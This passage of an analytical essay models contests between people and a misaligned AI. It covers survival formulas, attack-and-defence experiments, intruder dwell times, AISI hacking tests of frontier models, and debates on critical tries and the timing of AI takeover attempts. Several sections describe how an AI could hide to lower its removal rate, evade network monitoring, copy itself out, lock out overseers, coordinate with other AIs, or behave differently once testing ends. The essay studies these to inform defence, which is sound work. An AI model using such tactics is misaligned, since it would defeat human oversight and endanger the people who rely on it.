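Similar dependence between rounds can help human defenders survive. If the hazard is equally likely to be 2% in every round or zero in every round, people have a 57% chance of lasting 100 rounds, compared with 37% for a known hazard of 1%. Their chance of surviving forever is 50% instead of zero. Dependence can hurt defenders when they have several safeguards and need just one to work. Three independent monitors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss one in a thousand, but if all three missed the same attacks,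 they would together miss one in ten.

### A race between two hazards

In a contest between people and an AI, either side could suffer final defeat in any round. Suppose that in each round the AI wins for good with probability w, people remove it for good with probability s, and otherwise the contest continues. The AI's chance of winning in the first round is w. Its chance of winning in the second is (1 − w − s) × w, because the first round must end without a result. Adding up all the rounds gives

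w + (1 − w − s)w + (1 − w − s)²w + … = w / (w + s).

Rounds without a result affect how long the contest lasts but not who wins it. If the AI has a 0.1% chance of winning in each round (w) and the defenders have a 2% chance (s), the AI eventually wins with probability 0.1/2.1, or 4.8%.

| Rounds played | AI has won | People have removed the AI | Contest continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 18.2% | 80.9% |
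| 50 | 3.1% | 62.3% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 4.2% | 83.8% | 12.0% |
| No limit | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |

In this example, people have to succeed every time against an AI that needs to win only once, and they still win 95% of the time. Without any chance of removing the AI, they would be certain to lose eventually, because the 0.1% hazard would continue indefinitely. Even a small chance of removal makes losing unlikely, as long as it is large compared with w.

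An AI that only wants to persist must also succeed every time. Here it faces a hazard of 2% per round, twenty times the human hazard, and has a 16% chance of still running after 100 rounds, including the cases where it has won. A stalemate with these odds is much more dangerous for the AI than for people.

The AI can influence both w and s. By hiding and avoiding risks, it might cut its chance of a complete win in each round (w) from 0.1% to 0.05%, but also cut its chance of removal (s) from 2% to 0.05%. Its eventual chance of winning would rise from 4.8% to 50%, while people who saw fewer attacks might believe they had become safer. Slowing the contest down doesn't change the AI's eventual chance of winning if w and s fall in the same proportion. It helps people only if they use the time to lower w relative to s.

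The formula assumes that removal ends the danger. If people then build another AI with the same chances, they face a second race, in which they again have a 4.8% chance of losing. Each AI is now like one round in the survival formula, with a hazard of w/(w + s). The probability that humanity survives N such AIs in turn is

(s / (w + s))^N.

The chance that people defeat every AI is 38% for twenty AIs and 9% for fifty. People could win nearly every contest and still probably lose, because one complete win by an AI is permanent, while each human victory lasts only until somebody builds the next AI. Hellman argues that destroying all nuclear weapons would likewise not remove the danger, because people would still know how to make them and would be under great pressure to do so in a war.

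Removal therefore counts as a human victory only if it is final, or if later AIs are sufficiently less likely to win. If people learned enough from each contest to give the next AI half the previous one's chance of winning, they would have about a 91% chance of surviving an unlimited number of contests. Halving the danger each time would be hard, particularly if each AI is more capable than the last.

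### When each side chooses how hard to fight

These calculations treat the hazards as fixed in advance, but in practice they depend on how much each side is willing to spend, which depends on what it stands to gain. Economists model this as a contest in which neither side gets back what it spends, even if it wins. They call a defence "weakest-link" if it fails when any one part fails, and an attack "best-shot" if one successful attempt is enough.

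Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analysed a defender who has to hold every front against an attacker who needs to break through on only one. Each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total spending there. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, set out the full solution and showed that it is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither side would gain by changing its own. Let v_D be the value to the defender of holding all n fronts, and v_A the value to the attacker of breaking through. If v_D is at least (n − 1) × v_A, both spread their spending evenly. The defender outspends the attacker in the ratio of v_D to v_A, and so holds everything with probability

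(v_D / (v_A + v_D))^n.

The chance of holding every front is calculated in the same way as the chance of surviving several AIs in turn. A defender who values success five times as much as the attacker does will hold a single front 83% of the time, but will hold all four of four fronts only 48% of the time. To hold all four with 95% probability, the defender would have to value success about 78 times as much as the attacker does.

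Clark and Konrad found that with enough fronts, the defender gains nothing on average, even with an advantage on every front. The defender then sometimes surrenders by committing no resources to any front.

Kovenock and colleagues tested these predictions on 96 students at Purdue University. Each pair had four targets, and all the attacks happened at once. The defender's prize was always worth 200 tokens, while the attacker's was worth either 40 or 80. Some students played under Clark and Konrad's rule, which resembles a lottery because spending more improves a player's chances but doesn't guarantee a win. The others played under an auction rule, which gave each target to whoever spent more on it.

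The two rules should lead to different attacks. Under the lottery rule, the first few tokens spent on a target add the most to the attacker's chance of winning it, so the attacker should spend a little on all four. Under the auction rule, a small attack usually achieves nothing, so the attacker should attack one target chosen at random, or sometimes none. The predicted win rates below follow from the equilibrium strategies.

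| Rule and attacker's prize | Attacker wins, predicted | Attacker wins, observed | Attacker chose at most one target | Defender protected all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 52% | 51% | 54% | 92% |
| Lottery, 80 | 74% | 68% | 51% | 84% |
| Auction, 40 | 40% | 33% | 89% | 87% |
| Auction, 80 | 69% | 68% | 81% | 62% |

The theory predicted the results fairly well, but it was wrong about how attackers would behave under the lottery rule. They attacked all four targets only 24% of the time with the smaller prize and 32% with the larger one. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that concentrating on one target felt natural because one success was enough. Doing so seems to have reduced attackers' earnings. With the smaller prize, and excluding those who overspent wildly, attackers who chose one target would earn about 3.8 tokens on average, against 6.7 for those who attacked all four. The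 gap almost disappears when the overspenders are included.

Kovenock and colleagues also note that, in theory, making attacks cheaper has the same effect as making the prize more valuable. The larger prize can therefore represent an attacker whose costs have halved. Under the auction rule, the larger prize raised the attacker's share of wins from one third to two thirds. Defenders responded by giving up on all four targets 30% of the time, close to the predicted 37.5%.

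### The game of siege

An AI might attack repeatedly instead of everywhere at once. Deck and Sheremeta (2012), in *Fight or Flight?*, studied repeated attacks with a "game of siege", in which the two sides fight up to n battles, one after another. The side that spends more on a battle wins it. The attacker needs to win only one battle, while the defender has to win all n to receive the prize.

The solution works backward from the last battle. If the defender's prize is worth 150 and the attacker's 50, the defender's expected profit from that battle is 150 − 50 = 100. In the battle before that, the defender is therefore fighting for 100 and can expect to keep 50. With three battles left, the expected profit is zero, so a defender who faces four has nothing to gain from winning the first and should surrender immediately. In general, surrender is the best choice once the number of battles, n,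 reaches v_D/v_A + 1.

Deck and Sheremeta had 96 students at Chapman University play 20 sieges each, half as attacker and half as defender, with a new opponent every time. The attacker's prize was always 50.

| Battles | Defender's prize | Defender wins, predicted | Defender wins, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 31% | 41% |
| 3 | 100 | 0% | 29% |
| 4 | 150 | 0% | 27% |

As predicted, defenders did worse when they faced an extra battle or had less to protect. But in the first battles where surrendering by spending nothing was optimal in theory, they did so less than 5% of the time, and they didn't learn to do it over the 20 sieges. In the four-battle sieges, defenders lost 17.4 on average, when they would have lost nothing by surrendering, and attackers earned 3.2 instead of the 50 they could have expected from a defender who gave up. A stubborn defence can therefore make attacking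 much less attractive, even when the defence usually fails.

Students surrendered much more readily in the experiment with four simultaneous targets. One possible reason is that they could see at once everything the defence would require, while defenders in a siege see it one battle at a time.

The timing of attacks also differed from the theory, which predicts that attackers will spend less after each defeat. In nearly half of the sieges that lasted at least three battles, the attacker's largest attack was at least ten times the size of the next largest. Defenders spread their effort much more evenly. A quiet period is poor evidence that the hazard is low when the opponent saves its strength for one big attack.

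In Deck and Sheremeta's theory, a defender facing a siege with no last battle should surrender immediately, whatever the ratio of the prizes. The defender spends resources to win each battle, but winning brings it no closer to the prize. This result may not apply to people defending themselves against a persistent AI, because it depends partly on the defender receiving the prize only after the last battle, which never comes in an endless siege. People who held out would benefit from every year they survived, which could make each year's defence worthwhile.

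The attacker in the game can also return after every failed attack. Suppose instead that the defender repels each attack 75% of the time, and that half of the repelled attackers can never attack again. In each round, the attacker then wins with probability 25% and the defender wins permanently with probability 37.5%. By the race formula, the defender eventually wins 60% of the time. That chance would fall to zero if every repelled attacker could return and rise to 75% if none could.

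## Does a computer intruder need to succeed only once?

Someone who breaks into a computer network usually tries to go unnoticed, unlike the attacker in a siege, who is in plain view. Security specialists have argued for years about whether this helps the intruder or the defender.

The "defender's dilemma" is the computing version of the IRA's line about luck. Defenders have to protect every machine, while an intruder who gets into one can often take over the rest. RAND published a cybersecurity study called *The Defender's Dilemma*, by Libicki, Ablon and Webb. Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, argues that attack is easier than defence on the internet mainly because modern networks are very complex and because attackers can choose their time and method, while defenders have to prepare for every type of attack.

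The security specialist Richard Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, replied that intruders have a similar problem, which he called the "intruder's dilemma". Intruders leave traces, and the defender needs to detect only one to start responding. The more machines an intruder takes over, the more likely somebody is to notice. The dilemma depends on how much of the network the security team can see, which is often outside the team's control because other departments own the computers.

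The intruder gains more from one success in the first dilemma than the defenders do in the second. The intruder gets the network, while the defenders get only a chance to respond and still have to find everything the intruder has touched.

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), who worked for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, built a method of defence on the same idea. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* divided an intrusion into a "kill chain" of seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the intruder's goal. Every stage has to work, so defenders who block any one of them stop that attempt. The paper was about well-funded groups that attack the same targets for years. Such groups tend to reuse their tools and habits, so Hutchins and colleagues argued that defenders can learn from each attempt, including the failed ones, and make the next one less likely to succeed.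 A hazard could fall from round to round in this way, whereas under the defender's dilemma repeated attempts only help the attacker.

In about May 2011, Lockheed Martin found an intruder using valid login details. Staff had at first taken the intruder for a new colleague. "We almost missed it," the company's director of cybersecurity, Steve Adegbite, told Dark Reading in *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). One detection was enough for the company to repel the attack, but it came only after the intruder was inside.

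### How long intruders stay hidden

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, publishes yearly figures on "dwell time", the time between a break-in and its detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under false pretences. Spies using one hidden program stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, they can no longer find out how the break-in happened.

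Mandiant attributes the longer median largely to intruders who establish themselves on devices that ordinary monitoring doesn't cover. This supports Bejtlich's point about visibility, since defenders can't catch an intruder from traces that nobody records.

Dwell times can be turned into a rough hazard for the intruder. If the chance of detection is the same every day, a median of 14 days means a 4.8% chance per day, and a median of 122 days means about 0.6%. The intruder's chance of staying hidden then depends on how long the job takes:

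| Time the intruder needs | Hidden throughout, at a 14-day median | Hidden throughout, at a 122-day median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 95% | 99% |
| 14 days | 50% | 92% |
| 90 days | 1% | 60% |
| 365 days | Almost 0% | 13% |

The real chance surely varies, and Mandiant's cases are not a random sample. They leave out intruders who were never found, which makes detection look faster than it is. Ransomware gangs, who lock an organisation's data and demand payment, also make it look faster, because their dwell time ends when they announce themselves. But a company that catches an intruder within the hour has little reason to hire Mandiant, which makes detection look slower.

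Organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% the year before. In the other 48%, they learned of it from an outside party, which in ransomware cases may be the attackers.

### What one detection achieves

Detection helps most if it comes before the intruder reaches the goal. Two numbers would best settle the argument: how often defenders detect intruders that early, and how often intruders return after defenders remove them. Kutscher's figures include neither, though some of the other figures provide indirect evidence about them.

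Criminal groups increasingly divide the work: one group breaks in and passes the access to another, which does the damage. The median time between the break-in and the handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A defender who took a few hours to respond to the first alarm would have had a reasonable chance of acting in time in 2022, but very little in 2025. Ransomware gangs also now destroy backups and other means of recovery, so detecting an intrusion late helps less.

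In 2025, 30% of ransomware attacks started from an earlier compromise, double the share in 2024. Serious attacks therefore often start with an intrusion that looked minor or that nobody saw. The figure doesn't measure how often intruders return after being removed, because the second intruder is often a different group and the defenders may never have noticed the first. Kutscher adds that some of the spies' hidden programs routinely survive standard clean-up, so defenders can believe they have removed an intruder who is still there.

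The closest thing to an experiment is a test by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, which published the results in August 2026. With permission, the same team of testers attacked a government services body and a water utility at the same time. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at one organisation caught the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms buried the real ones and nobody did anything. The testers read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed.

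The testers nevertheless took over both networks and reached the systems that each organisation had named as its most sensitive. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that only one organisation detected and contained the initial intrusion. That organisation's staff did what a defender needs to do under the intruder's dilemma by ending that attempt, but the testers tried again and succeeded.

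Two organisations are a small sample, and an exercise may go on after real criminals, who can look for an easier victim, would have given up. A spy who wants one particular company's secrets doesn't have that option, and neither would an AI that needed its own developer's computers.

### What AI changed in 2026

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. The models had to take control of the research systems in Zero Energy, a simulated company network with many standard defences. In an earlier network, AISI had planted a route for models to find, but it planted none in this one. The success rates below come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the times and costs come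 from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed twelve times in a row 5% of the time, but even 78% would be a large increase since the spring. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the earlier, easier network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of that attack's 32 steps.

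Hutchins and colleagues relied on long chains of steps being fragile, but a chain is much less fragile when the attacker seldom fails at any one step. If a model completes a chain of 32 independent steps three times in ten, it succeeds at each step about 96% of the time. If it succeeded at each step 99.7% of the time, it would complete the chain nine times in ten.

The Zero Energy result is evidence about getting into protected systems, but it is little evidence about staying hidden. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no security staff were watching and no person or AI responded to alarms. In July, AISI had listed the lack of active defenders as a gap in its test networks, along with the lack of any penalty for setting off alerts. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an intruder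 with a foothold would, so the test is weaker evidence about breaking in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. The network was also small, with no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against helping with hacking, which are active in the public versions. That matters a great deal for predicting what criminals can do with the models. It matters less for a misaligned AI, since training to refuse users' hacking requests might not stop a model that had decided to attack its developer.

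AISI's test did not measure whether a security team would have caught GPT-6.2 Astra. At the 4.8% daily hazard worked out above, a run of 15.4 hours would carry only about a 3% risk of detection. But the better of the two teams in CISA's exercise reacted within 20 minutes, and a team that quick could have interrupted the model dozens of times if the model's activity had set off an alarm that somebody took seriously.

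Real attacks provide some evidence of the intruder's dilemma. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's assessment that these tools are fast, cheap and exhaustive, but also noisy and so easy to detect. Trying every way into a system makes a tool more likely to find one that works, but also more likely to be detected. The NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

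The agency also said that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that none of the weaknesses were new. But in AISI's test, both Astra models succeeded every time against a network that followed many good practices. Good practice can be enough against the attacks the NCSC described, which mostly relied on cheap open models or illegally resold access, and still fall short against the models AISI tested, which were two of the strongest in existence and ran without their safeguards.

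Calling these attacks preventable is less reassuring than it sounds, because to prevent them an organisation has to follow good practice everywhere, which is the defender's dilemma. Many gaps used to cause no harm because nobody happened to look for them. According to the NCSC, a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

Defenders have AI too, but David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects it to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. The agency's *One does not simply defend agentically* also says that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that mistakes harm defenders more. A defensive agent that wrongly disconnects a hospital's records causes the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent, whereas an attacker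 loses little if its agent crashes a stranger's server.

### Entry, staying and reaching the goal

The defender's dilemma describes entry well. An intruder needs only one gap, each attempt takes little effort, and AI has made the search for gaps faster and more thorough. Defenders can still close most of the gaps that attackers now use, but they can't assume that attackers will overlook any that remain.

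Once the intruder is inside, the intruder's dilemma starts to apply, and it gets worse with every extra day and machine. It applies only where somebody is watching and acts on what they see. The spies who last 122 days or more have mostly escaped it by finding places where nobody looks, rather than by being lucky every day.

The outcome then depends on whether the intruder can finish before the defenders respond. Kissinger's guerrilla could win by lasting, and a spy who wants a steady supply of secrets also has to last, which means evading the defenders every day. A thief who needs one file, or a gang that needs an afternoon to lock a company's data, may finish before anyone responds to the first alarm. Defenders can stop either of them by detecting the intrusion in time, but as CISA's exercise showed, this may stop only that attempt.

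A misaligned AI working inside its developer's network would not need to break in. Like the intruder at Lockheed Martin, it would have valid access and look like a colleague, so the defender's advantage would have to come from watching what it did. If it wanted only to copy itself to an outside machine, it might need to go unnoticed for just a few hours. A takeover plan that needed 90 days of hidden work would have about a 1% chance of staying secret at the typical intruder's rate of detection, but a 60% chance at the spies' rate. The developer's safety would therefore depend heavily on monitoring every part of its network.

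## Which side can recover from a failed attempt?

When staff at one organisation cut off CISA's testers, the testers tried again and still took over the network. An AI caught inside its developer's network might not get a second attempt, and people might not get one if they failed to catch it. A critical try is an attempt whose failure removes the chance to try again. Writers on AI risk mostly apply the idea to people building a powerful AI, but it can also apply to an AI trying to take over.

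### One project, many smaller tries

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* in May 2026 to explain why people would get only one real try at building a superintelligence. The argument has four steps:

1. A project can consist of parts that people can retry and still allow only one try overall. A new company can redesign its shoes many times, but it closes for good when its money runs out.
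2. A way to correct mistakes does not change this if a mistake can disable it. Wings keep an aeroplane in the air, but it still has weight and will fall if they fail.
3. People can safely test only AIs that are too weak to defeat them, so they cannot test an AI under the conditions that matter most. Someone who repays ten dollars may still steal a billion, because a clever thief waits for the billion.
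4. If an AI strong enough to defeat humanity turns against it, nobody will be left to use the lesson.

Yudkowsky concludes that all human efforts and backup plans together make up a single try, including any reliance on several superintelligences to keep each other in check. If that try failed, people would have nothing to fall back on.

Viking 1, an American lander that reached Mars in July 1976, is an example of how a mistake can prevent its own correction. Nobody could repair the lander by hand, but engineers could send it new software by radio. On 11 November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. NASA JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* describes several months of unsuccessful efforts to regain contact.

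Viking 1 is a good example of an error that destroys the means of fixing errors. An AI that controlled its developer's network could do the same deliberately, by locking out the people who might shut it down. The lander is a weaker example of a project with only one try. According to NASA, its primary mission had ended in November 1976, so the fatal error came six years later, when the lander was sending back weather reports. NASA had also landed a second Viking, whereas humanity has no duplicate and could make its fatal error at the start.

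Yudkowsky's other space probe, the Mars Observer, is a better example of losing a whole project. It lost contact with Earth three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The likely cause was vapour that had leaked into its fuel lines over 11 months in zero gravity, which no test on Earth had reproduced.

### Learning enough beforehand

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, a researcher in alignment (making AIs pursue the goals their developers intend), had answered an earlier version of the argument. He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thought they could learn from earlier experiments and failures. He argued that weaker AIs will come first, and that developers can keep training them as their abilities gradually grow, instead of making one jump from a safe system to a dangerous one. Researchers can also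 study AIs that fake good behavior while those AIs are not yet dangerous. He worried more about institutions, because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before it is too late.

In the discussion under *Irretrievability*, the alignment researcher Sam Marks argued that every level of AI ability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker AIs can substantially reduce that chance. How much this work helps depends on how long people have with the weaker AIs, how well they use the time and how closely those AIs resemble the stronger ones.

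Yudkowsky's defenders replied that people may learn something and still not learn enough. One compared this to asking whether a business will sell enough paintings to pay this month's rent. The fact that sales bring in money doesn't answer that question. NASA lost the Mars Observer even though it had learned a great deal from earlier probes.

Both sides accept that there will be a critical try and that earlier failures teach something. They disagree about how much of the lesson will carry over, and the essay gives no estimate. The outcome also depends on how many safeguards have to work. Suppose people develop five safeguards on weaker AIs, and each has an 80% chance of working on a much stronger one. If the safeguards fail independently, there is a 33% chance that all five work, but a 99.97% chance that at least one does. People would be fairly safe if one working safeguard, such as a monitor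 that catches the AI in time, were enough, but they would probably lose if the AI could exploit any single failure.

Progress in small steps doesn't guarantee that the lessons from one step will apply to the next. One of the essay's readers gave the example of a nuclear bomb that might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, and then one a fifth as powerful, helps only if the smaller explosions show early signs of the danger.

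Another reader, a former aerospace engineer, said that until about 2009, roughly half of cubesats, which are very small satellites, never made contact after launch or stopped transmitting within days. The failure rate later dropped to around 20%, partly because newcomers could buy parts that had already flown. Practice helped a lot, but those builders survived their failures, and satellites don't deliberately hide their faults during testing.

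Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, called this a huge difference between AI and almost every other kind of engineering. An AI that can recognise a test can behave differently once the test is over. Kokotajlo treats "first" as a matter of degree, so a try is more of a first the more it differs from everything before it. Tests that an AI can't distinguish from real use would make the eventual try less of a first, and monitoring and backups that limit the damage would make it less critical. Kokotajlo also expects more than one critical try, because each generation of AI would help build the next, so the risks would add up.

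### Which failures would be final?

Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* calls an action a critical try with respect to an assumption if the action relies on that assumption and would be fatal if the assumption were wrong. The term describes how bad failure would be, not how likely it is. For example, drinking from a bottle of water is a critical try with respect to the assumption that the water isn't poisoned, but few people worry about this because the assumption is almost certainly true.

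With AI, the assumption changes as the systems improve. At first, people can rely on an AI being unable to take over. Once it has a decisive strategic advantage, they have to rely on it not choosing to. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of advantage, which need different things to go wrong:

| Kind of advantage | What would defeat people | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries to take over | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
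| Coordination | Several AIs agree to take over together | Rely less on AIs to police other AIs, and stop them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs seek power at around the same time, without an agreement | Very hard, since preventing coordination is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Several AIs seek power over a longer period, without an agreement | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

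If people can restrain one powerful AI only with other powerful AIs, the whole group may be able to take over together. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from ever gaining a unilateral advantage, but expects a group to gain a coordination advantage eventually if development continues unabated.

The time between attempts matters too. If two AIs escape in different countries within a few days of each other, people have to handle both at once, which may be fatal even if they could have survived either escape alone. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with the first AI before the second gets going.

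These advantages also grow gradually. An AI's chance of success might be 1% in one generation, 10% in the next and 50% later, so people may not know which attempt is critical. Even an AI with a 1% chance could succeed, and people would learn from its attempt only if it failed.

### When the AI has only one try

Both sides in a contest can face a critical try at the same time, meaning that neither could recover from failure. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building in 1929. French commanders expected German troops to take at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, giving France time to move its own troops. The Germans crossed faster, and France fell in 1940. A reader replied that the German attack was also a one-shot plan, and it worked.

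Germany had only one try, but it could still learn and change its plan before attacking France. According to History Today's *‘The Maginot Line’ by Kevin Passmore review*, the original idea of sweeping through Belgium to the coast would have been less immediately disastrous for French forces. Instead, Germany concentrated its tanks and aircraft on the weakest French defences, at Dinant and Sedan.

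Another reader pointed out that the weaker side has a better chance in a single contest than in a series. A player who wins 70% of individual games would win a best-of-five match 84% of the time. If the AI is the stronger player, humans might therefore prefer that each side get one try. They would be much worse off if only the AI could try again.

An AI has only one try if all of the following are true:

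- **People recognise the attempt.** If an AI releases a pathogen that turns out to be harmless and nobody traces it, the AI can try something else.
- **People can stop every copy.** An AI's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the AI. A stolen file could restart it long after its developer had deleted the original.
- **People don't build it again.** If a developer trains the next model in much the same way, it may end up with the same goals, even if it has no memory of the failed attempt.

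Discovery would usually set the AI back even when one of these conditions failed. People could inspect related models, close the route it had used and test new defences on a preserved copy. These steps would make the task harder for its surviving copies.

Whether copies get another try also depends on what they want. Carlsmith counts copies and successors as one agent if they share a history and work towards the same outcome in the world, whichever of them achieves it. Such an agent might sacrifice one copy to help the rest. If each copy cares only about itself, a copy that people catch has lost for good, even if others are still running.

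One reader of *Irretrievability* guessed that an AI would get somewhere between 10 and 1,000 tries. At a 1% chance of success per try, the AI would probably fail with 10 tries and almost certainly win with 1,000.

A deleted AI can't use what it learned, but later AIs may read about it. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), the writer Gwern discusses Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that became known in 2023 for threatening users. People posted so many transcripts and articles about Sydney that later models could learn the persona from their training data. Gwern cites reports of similar personas in several other models, most strikingly in a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 without the usual tuning.

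Detailed accounts of a failed takeover could reach later AIs in the same way. Publishing them would help other defenders but could also show a future AI what to avoid. Developers could try to filter the accounts out of the training data. Even so, people would usually learn more than the AI from a failure they detected, because they would still have the records and perhaps the AI itself. If people missed the failure, the AI's surviving copies would learn more.

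### Who attacks first?

If several AIs are secretly planning takeovers, one that attacks too soon can spoil the plans of the rest. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) presents a simple model of this. The title refers to a video of an online game in which a player charges at the monsters while his team is still planning, and gets the team killed.

In the model, a thousand misaligned AIs start preparing at the same time. Each estimates how many years it needs to reach, say, an 80% chance of victory, and attacks when that time is up. The correct answer is 10 years. The estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 2 years, so about two thirds lie between 8 and 12. The AI with the lowest estimate attacks first, most likely after about 3.8 years.

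The result follows from a short formula. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a normally distributed number lies less than z standard deviations above its average. One AI is still waiting after t years with probability 1 − Φ((t − 10)/2). If the estimates are independent, the probability that all n AIs are still waiting is

[1 − Φ((t − 10)/2)]^n.

The table compares titotal's simulations with exact results from this formula. The median is the time by which the first attack has happened in half of all cases.

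| AIs | Most likely first attack, simulated | Median first attack | At least 4 years early | Not early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8 years | 3.6 years | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| 10 | 7.5 years | 7.0 years | 21% | 0.1% |
| 3 | – | 8.4 years | 7% | 12.5% |

titotal judged that, with three AIs, the first attack is about as likely to come at least four years early as on time. By the formula, it is only about half as likely to come that early as on time. Under both estimates, the first attack is usually premature even with three AIs.

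The results depend on the AIs making independent mistakes. A thousand copies of one model might all make the same estimate. They would then behave like a single AI and have a 50% chance of not attacking early. If shared errors accounted for half the variance in the estimates, the median first attack by a thousand AIs would come after about 5.5 years instead of 3.6. The number of differently trained AIs therefore matters more than the number of copies.

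A premature attack can also succeed. The model specifies when an AI would have an 80% chance of winning, but not what its chance would be after four years. If that chance were already 30%, a failed attack at that point would warn the defenders, but they would have a 30% risk of losing to it instead.

### Could people miss the warning?

Rapid growth in AI abilities is the most obvious problem for the model. titotal accepts that there might be no warning if an AI went from harmless to world-destroying quickly enough, but thinks such a jump is extremely unlikely. Weaker AIs might also attack before any AI began such a jump.

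titotal also tried a version with fast but less extreme growth. Developers released new AIs over five years, while the preparation needed fell from 10 years to 1 and the standard deviation of the estimates fell from 3 years to 1. Over 10,000 simulations, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. The later AIs were far more capable, but they arrived too late to stop an early one from giving the others away.

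The AIs did better when releases continued for 50 years and the preparation needed fell from 100 years to 1. An AI released at the end would attack in about year 51. One released at the start would attack sooner only if it underestimated the preparation it needed by 49 years, which is very unlikely when the errors have a standard deviation of 10 years. When titotal reduced the initial 100 years to 70, an error of 19 years was enough, and the first attack was premature again. Capable AIs therefore get a chance to attack if the weaker ones before them accurately judge how much preparation they need.

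The AIs might also agree to wait. titotal doubts that thousands of differently trained AIs could keep such an agreement, since even the rational ones couldn't be sure that the others were rational, and people might discover the plot. This argument is less reassuring if only a few AIs matter, or if most are copies with the same goals.

An early attack could also set off others. titotal expects some of the remaining AIs to attack in desperation, knowing a crackdown is coming. In titotal's illustrative story, people defeat them all. Carlsmith describes a worse possibility, in which other AIs join the first attack because they expect it to succeed and want a share of the gains. An attack that would have failed on its own could then become the critical one.

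Very cautious AIs would wait until they were almost certain of winning. In the basic model, each of the thousand AIs would have to add about 6.4 years to its estimate to give the first attack an even chance of not coming too early. titotal thinks some might be that careful, but not all. Waiting increases the risk that people discover an AI or that a more powerful rival replaces it. A flawed AI might even accept a one-in-a-million chance of winning if it valued winning highly enough.

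The model stops at the first attack, but the cautious AIs would remain afterwards. If people caught only the reckless ones, the rest would be harder to catch on average, and people might wrongly conclude that the problem had become rarer.

People also have to recognise an early failure as a warning. Gwern argues that people infer a "warning shot" rather than observe it, because by definition nothing terrible happened. The same event can look like a narrow escape to one person and a minor, easily fixed bug to another. An incompetent attempt may even be funny, like a small child threatening to kill an adult. People joked about Sydney's threats, and Gwern thinks this made later threats of the same kind harder to take seriously.

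titotal agrees that a single feeble attack could give people a false sense of security, but expects a series of increasingly strong attacks to convince them. Gwern expects repetition to have the opposite effect. Investigators of industrial accidents often find many earlier faults that caused no immediate harm, which staff had come to accept as normal. The difference may lie in whether the failures get visibly worse. Repeated attempts that kill more people each time are hard to get used to, but attempts that developers stop and patch before anyone is hurt could easily become routine.

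## How long can a hider evade searchers?

People who recognise an AI's failed attempt as a warning still have to find any copies that survived it. A copy whose only goal is to persist can run from searchers it detects, or hide where they may not look. Mathematicians study running as a pursuit game, in which both sides see each other, and hiding as a search game, in which they don't.

### Cops and robbers

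In the best-known pursuit game, a team of cops chases a robber around a network of points and links. The cops choose their starting points, and then the robber chooses one. In each round, every cop moves along one link or stays put, and then the robber does the same. The cops win if one of them reaches the robber's point. The robber, like the angel in the angel problem, wins only by avoiding capture forever.

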